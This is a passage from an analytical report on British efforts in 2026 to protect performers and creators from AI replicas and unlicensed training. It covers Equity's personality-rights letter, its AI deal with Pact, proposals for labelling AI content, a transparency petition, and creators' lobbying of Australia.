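On 30 September Nandy told the Labour Party conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images". She spoke after Georgia Harrison, a television personality, described how somebody had put a private video of her online. Equity (2026) welcomed the pledge and asked Nandy to go further by creating "personality rights". Its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, argued that performers were especially exposed because recordings of them were widely available, but that anyone could become a target.

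In November Equity made the demand in an open letter to Nandy that the public could sign. The signing page, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, shows ten signatures on 19 November and 5,000 six days later. On 30 November the entertainment journalist Jacob Bryant (2026) reported more than 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) named Olivia Colman, Emma Thompson, Ian McKellen and Cate Blanchett among the signatories. It described all 5,000 as members of Equity, but the union had also invited its supporters to sign, so some signatories may not have been members.

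Equity wanted the new rights to cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) explains that the rights would have two parts. Everyone, including politicians, could object to an unauthorised replica of themselves or to words falsely attributed to them. Professional performers would also have a property right, which they could license for agreed uses and periods.

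The property right could revive musicians' dispute with their record labels. An actor can sell or license property, so a producer might offer a newcomer a part only if she also licensed her face. A famous actor could refuse, but a newcomer might not feel able to. Limits on the use and length of each licence would help if the law or a union agreement enforced them.

The signatories told Nandy that "currently, there are no protections in place", which was too sweeping. British law already made it a crime to create or share fake intimate images of someone without permission. *Digital replicas in the UK* (Moore, Gray and Catchpole, 2026), written by three Bird & Bird lawyers for businesses that wanted to use people's names and likenesses commercially, had just summarised the existing protections.

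John Enser of the law firm CMS said that anyone who used an actor's voice to make a deepfake had "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that those rights might belong to a film studio. Performers had "no direct protections", he said, and would need a new law to get them. An actor whose voice somebody had cloned from a film might therefore have to rely on the studio to sue, and the studio might not want to.

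Equity's letter also grouped several different harms. *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (Bosher, 2026) distinguishes between disinformation, demeaning content and the displacement of creative workers. A criminal offence or a duty to remove material quickly might deal with a fake speech by a politician or a fake sexual image. Neither would help a voice actor whose client had replaced her with a clone of her voice, but a right to refuse or charge for that use would be useful. Even that right would not protect her from losing work to a colleague who licensed his own voice for a thousand AI-generated adverts.

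Nandy had spoken about abuse, and the signatories wrote much of their letter about abuse and threats to democracy as well as lost work. This emphasis on wider harms probably broadened support for personality rights. It also meant the government could act against abusive images, which few people would oppose, without giving performers a right they could license.

*Personal Data (Digital Twin)* sets out another approach, a bill that would ban making a "digital twin" of a person without explicit consent. Children under 13 could not give that consent. Onwurah planned to bring the bill to the Commons on 9 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

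She was mainly concerned with companies that model people's behaviour to predict it and sell advertising, although her definition also covered deepfakes. Her bill relied on data protection law, so it would have given actors a right to refuse but no new property right to license. She also suggested exempting dead people from the consent requirement, which would not have helped a family that wanted to stop somebody recreating a dead singer's voice.

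At the end of November the culture department said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", a phrase Kendall had used in March. Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, also reported the department's new promise to begin the consultation before the end of the year. Even if ministers keep that promise, they will have to consider the responses before they can propose a law.

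### Equity's deal with producers

Performers could bargain with their employers without waiting for Parliament. In late 2025, after a campaign backed by the actors Harriet Walter and Hugh Bonneville, Equity's film and television members voted overwhelmingly in support of refusing digital scans on set. These scans record a performer's face and body in enough detail to build a digital copy, so productions that need them have a reason to negotiate.

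On 17 November 2026, Creamer reported in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that Equity had secured collective AI protections in film and television. The union called them the first of their kind in the UK, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). It negotiated them with Pact, the producers' trade body, as part of a three-year offer that also covered pay.

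EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reported that nearly 8,000 members had until 30 November to vote on the offer, which Equity recommended accepting. On films with budgets above £50 million, specified minimum fees would rise by 24.1% over the three years, with 17% of that in the first year. Members were voting on pay and the AI terms together, so a large majority in favour would not prove they were satisfied with the AI terms.

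Four parts of the deal concerned AI, including one on digital replicas, but Equity failed to win contractual safeguards on deleting replicas. This matters because a production company that keeps a scan after filming could be tempted to reuse it, and the actor may have no way of knowing.

A union agreement also binds only the producers who work under it. Equity says those producers make most British film and television drama, but the agreement cannot stop someone else using a phone app to put an actor's face in an advert. The union needed legislation for that, so it was collecting signatures while its members voted.

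### Labels on AI-generated content

Kendall's labelling taskforce was meant to propose best practice for telling people when AI had made something. In his May answer, two months after Kendall announced the taskforce, Narayan said the government "has committed to establishing" it. He said labels could help consumers and protect them against disinformation and harmful deepfakes. In October, Dinenage was still asking how far the government had got and whether it expected to publish the interim report on time.

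On its policy page, UK Music called for a law requiring labels on content made wholly by AI, rather than best practice alone. It pointed out that no British law required labels on AI-generated content. Such a law would be fairly easy to apply to a song generated from a single written prompt. But it would not cover a song by a human writer with an AI-generated singer, and companies could avoid the label by adding a small human contribution.

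Labelling AI output would help musicians only indirectly. Listeners could avoid AI music and streaming services could separate it, but songwriters whose work had trained the model would still receive nothing. This may be one reason labelling aroused less opposition than rules on training data. Labelling was also part of the disinformation debate, so ministers had reasons to want it that had little to do with copyright.

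### The petition for a transparency duty

In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition on Parliament's website, Phelan revived the demand that Beeban Kidron had taken through the Lords in 2025. Phelan asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they had used, in enough detail for creators to identify their own work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences.

The petition opened on 29 April 2026 and passed 10,000 signatures by 12 August, which obliged the government to respond. By late August it had 10,463. Parliament considers petitions for debate at 100,000 signatures, which this one was very unlikely to reach by its closing date of 29 October.

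In August the petition had fewer signatures than the government's consultation had respondents, although signing a petition takes much less effort. Some people who had protested against the opt-out may have thought they had already won. A disclosure duty was also harder to explain to the public than a plan that newspapers had called theft.

The children's book illustrators Chris Haughton, Simona Ciraolo, Ged Adamson, Benji Davies and Momoko Abe started a campaign called We Are Better Than This, with a video voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes. They asked supporters to sign the petition and donate towards printing, a website and administration.

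The illustrators accused the government of "protecting Big Tech instead of the people" and called for a future that put people and the planet first. They also appealed to parents' concern for their children's futures. Their aims were broader than those of the trade bodies, and they had far less money. The newspapers had given Make It Fair their front pages for free, while the illustrators were raising funds to pay for printing.

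The government replied to the petition on 27 August. As it had in March, it accepted that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights". It said its review would consider what information would be useful to creators, what developers could reasonably provide, and how disclosure could support licensing and enforcement. This work would help it decide "whether there is an appropriate role for government", including a duty like the one the petition proposed.

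By March, ministers had retreated from promising legislation to offering best practice. The commitment had weakened further by August, when they had not decided whether the government should have a role at all. They said they would consider a statutory duty but gave no date for a decision.

The government also repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. This could reassure campaigners, since the opt-out had failed that test. But the government could also use the test to refuse a transparency duty, because AI companies had consistently said that disclosing individual works was unworkable.

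### Collective licences and independent creatives

Collective licensing depended less on ministers than the campaign's other demands did. Publishers' Licensing Services launched the first stage of its AI licence in March without a new law. In May, when the government answered the Lords committee, Keeley said in the committee's announcement that a British licensing market was emerging and that ministers now needed to create the right conditions for it. In October, Dinenage asked Murray what the government was doing to support that market, particularly for smaller and independent creators.

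The government's brief answer to the petition gives the fullest indication of its plans. The government said it was "monitoring the development of licensing markets" and setting up a working group for "smaller and independent creative organisations". In March, Kendall had planned to help individual creators as well as small organisations. The newer wording may just be shorthand, but it does not mention individuals, and a working group made up only of small companies might not put a freelance illustrator's interests first.

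A working group could help creators agree standard terms or find a body to represent them, but it could not make an AI company buy a licence, and it could not tell an illustrator whether the company had copied her drawings. Progress for independent creatives therefore depended partly on the transparency review, which had no deadline either.

### The letter to Australia

A year after ruling out a broad exception for text and data mining, the Australian government was considering an opt-out. On 22 October, the Creators' Rights Alliance announced that all 23 of its members had signed a letter urging the government not to introduce one (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026).

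British creators had a direct interest in Australia's decision, because an opt-out scheme would let developers copy British novels and photographs there for commercial training unless the rights holders had opted out. They would have to find out about the Australian scheme and opt out of it, even though their own government had stopped proposing one.

The alliance relied on Ed Newton-Rex's case against opt-outs and added the example of LAION-5B, which is used to train image generators and refers to almost six billion images. The alliance thought that opting out every copy of a work from collections on that scale might be impossible, and it asked Australia to require permission instead.

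An Australian opt-out might make little immediate difference to British creators while AI developers can rely on fair use in the United States. It would matter much more if American courts ruled against the developers, because they could then move their training to Australia instead of buying licences.

The alliance also cited Britain as a precedent, telling the Australian government that the British proposals had met overwhelming opposition and "were consequently taken off the table". British ministers had never made quite so final a decision.
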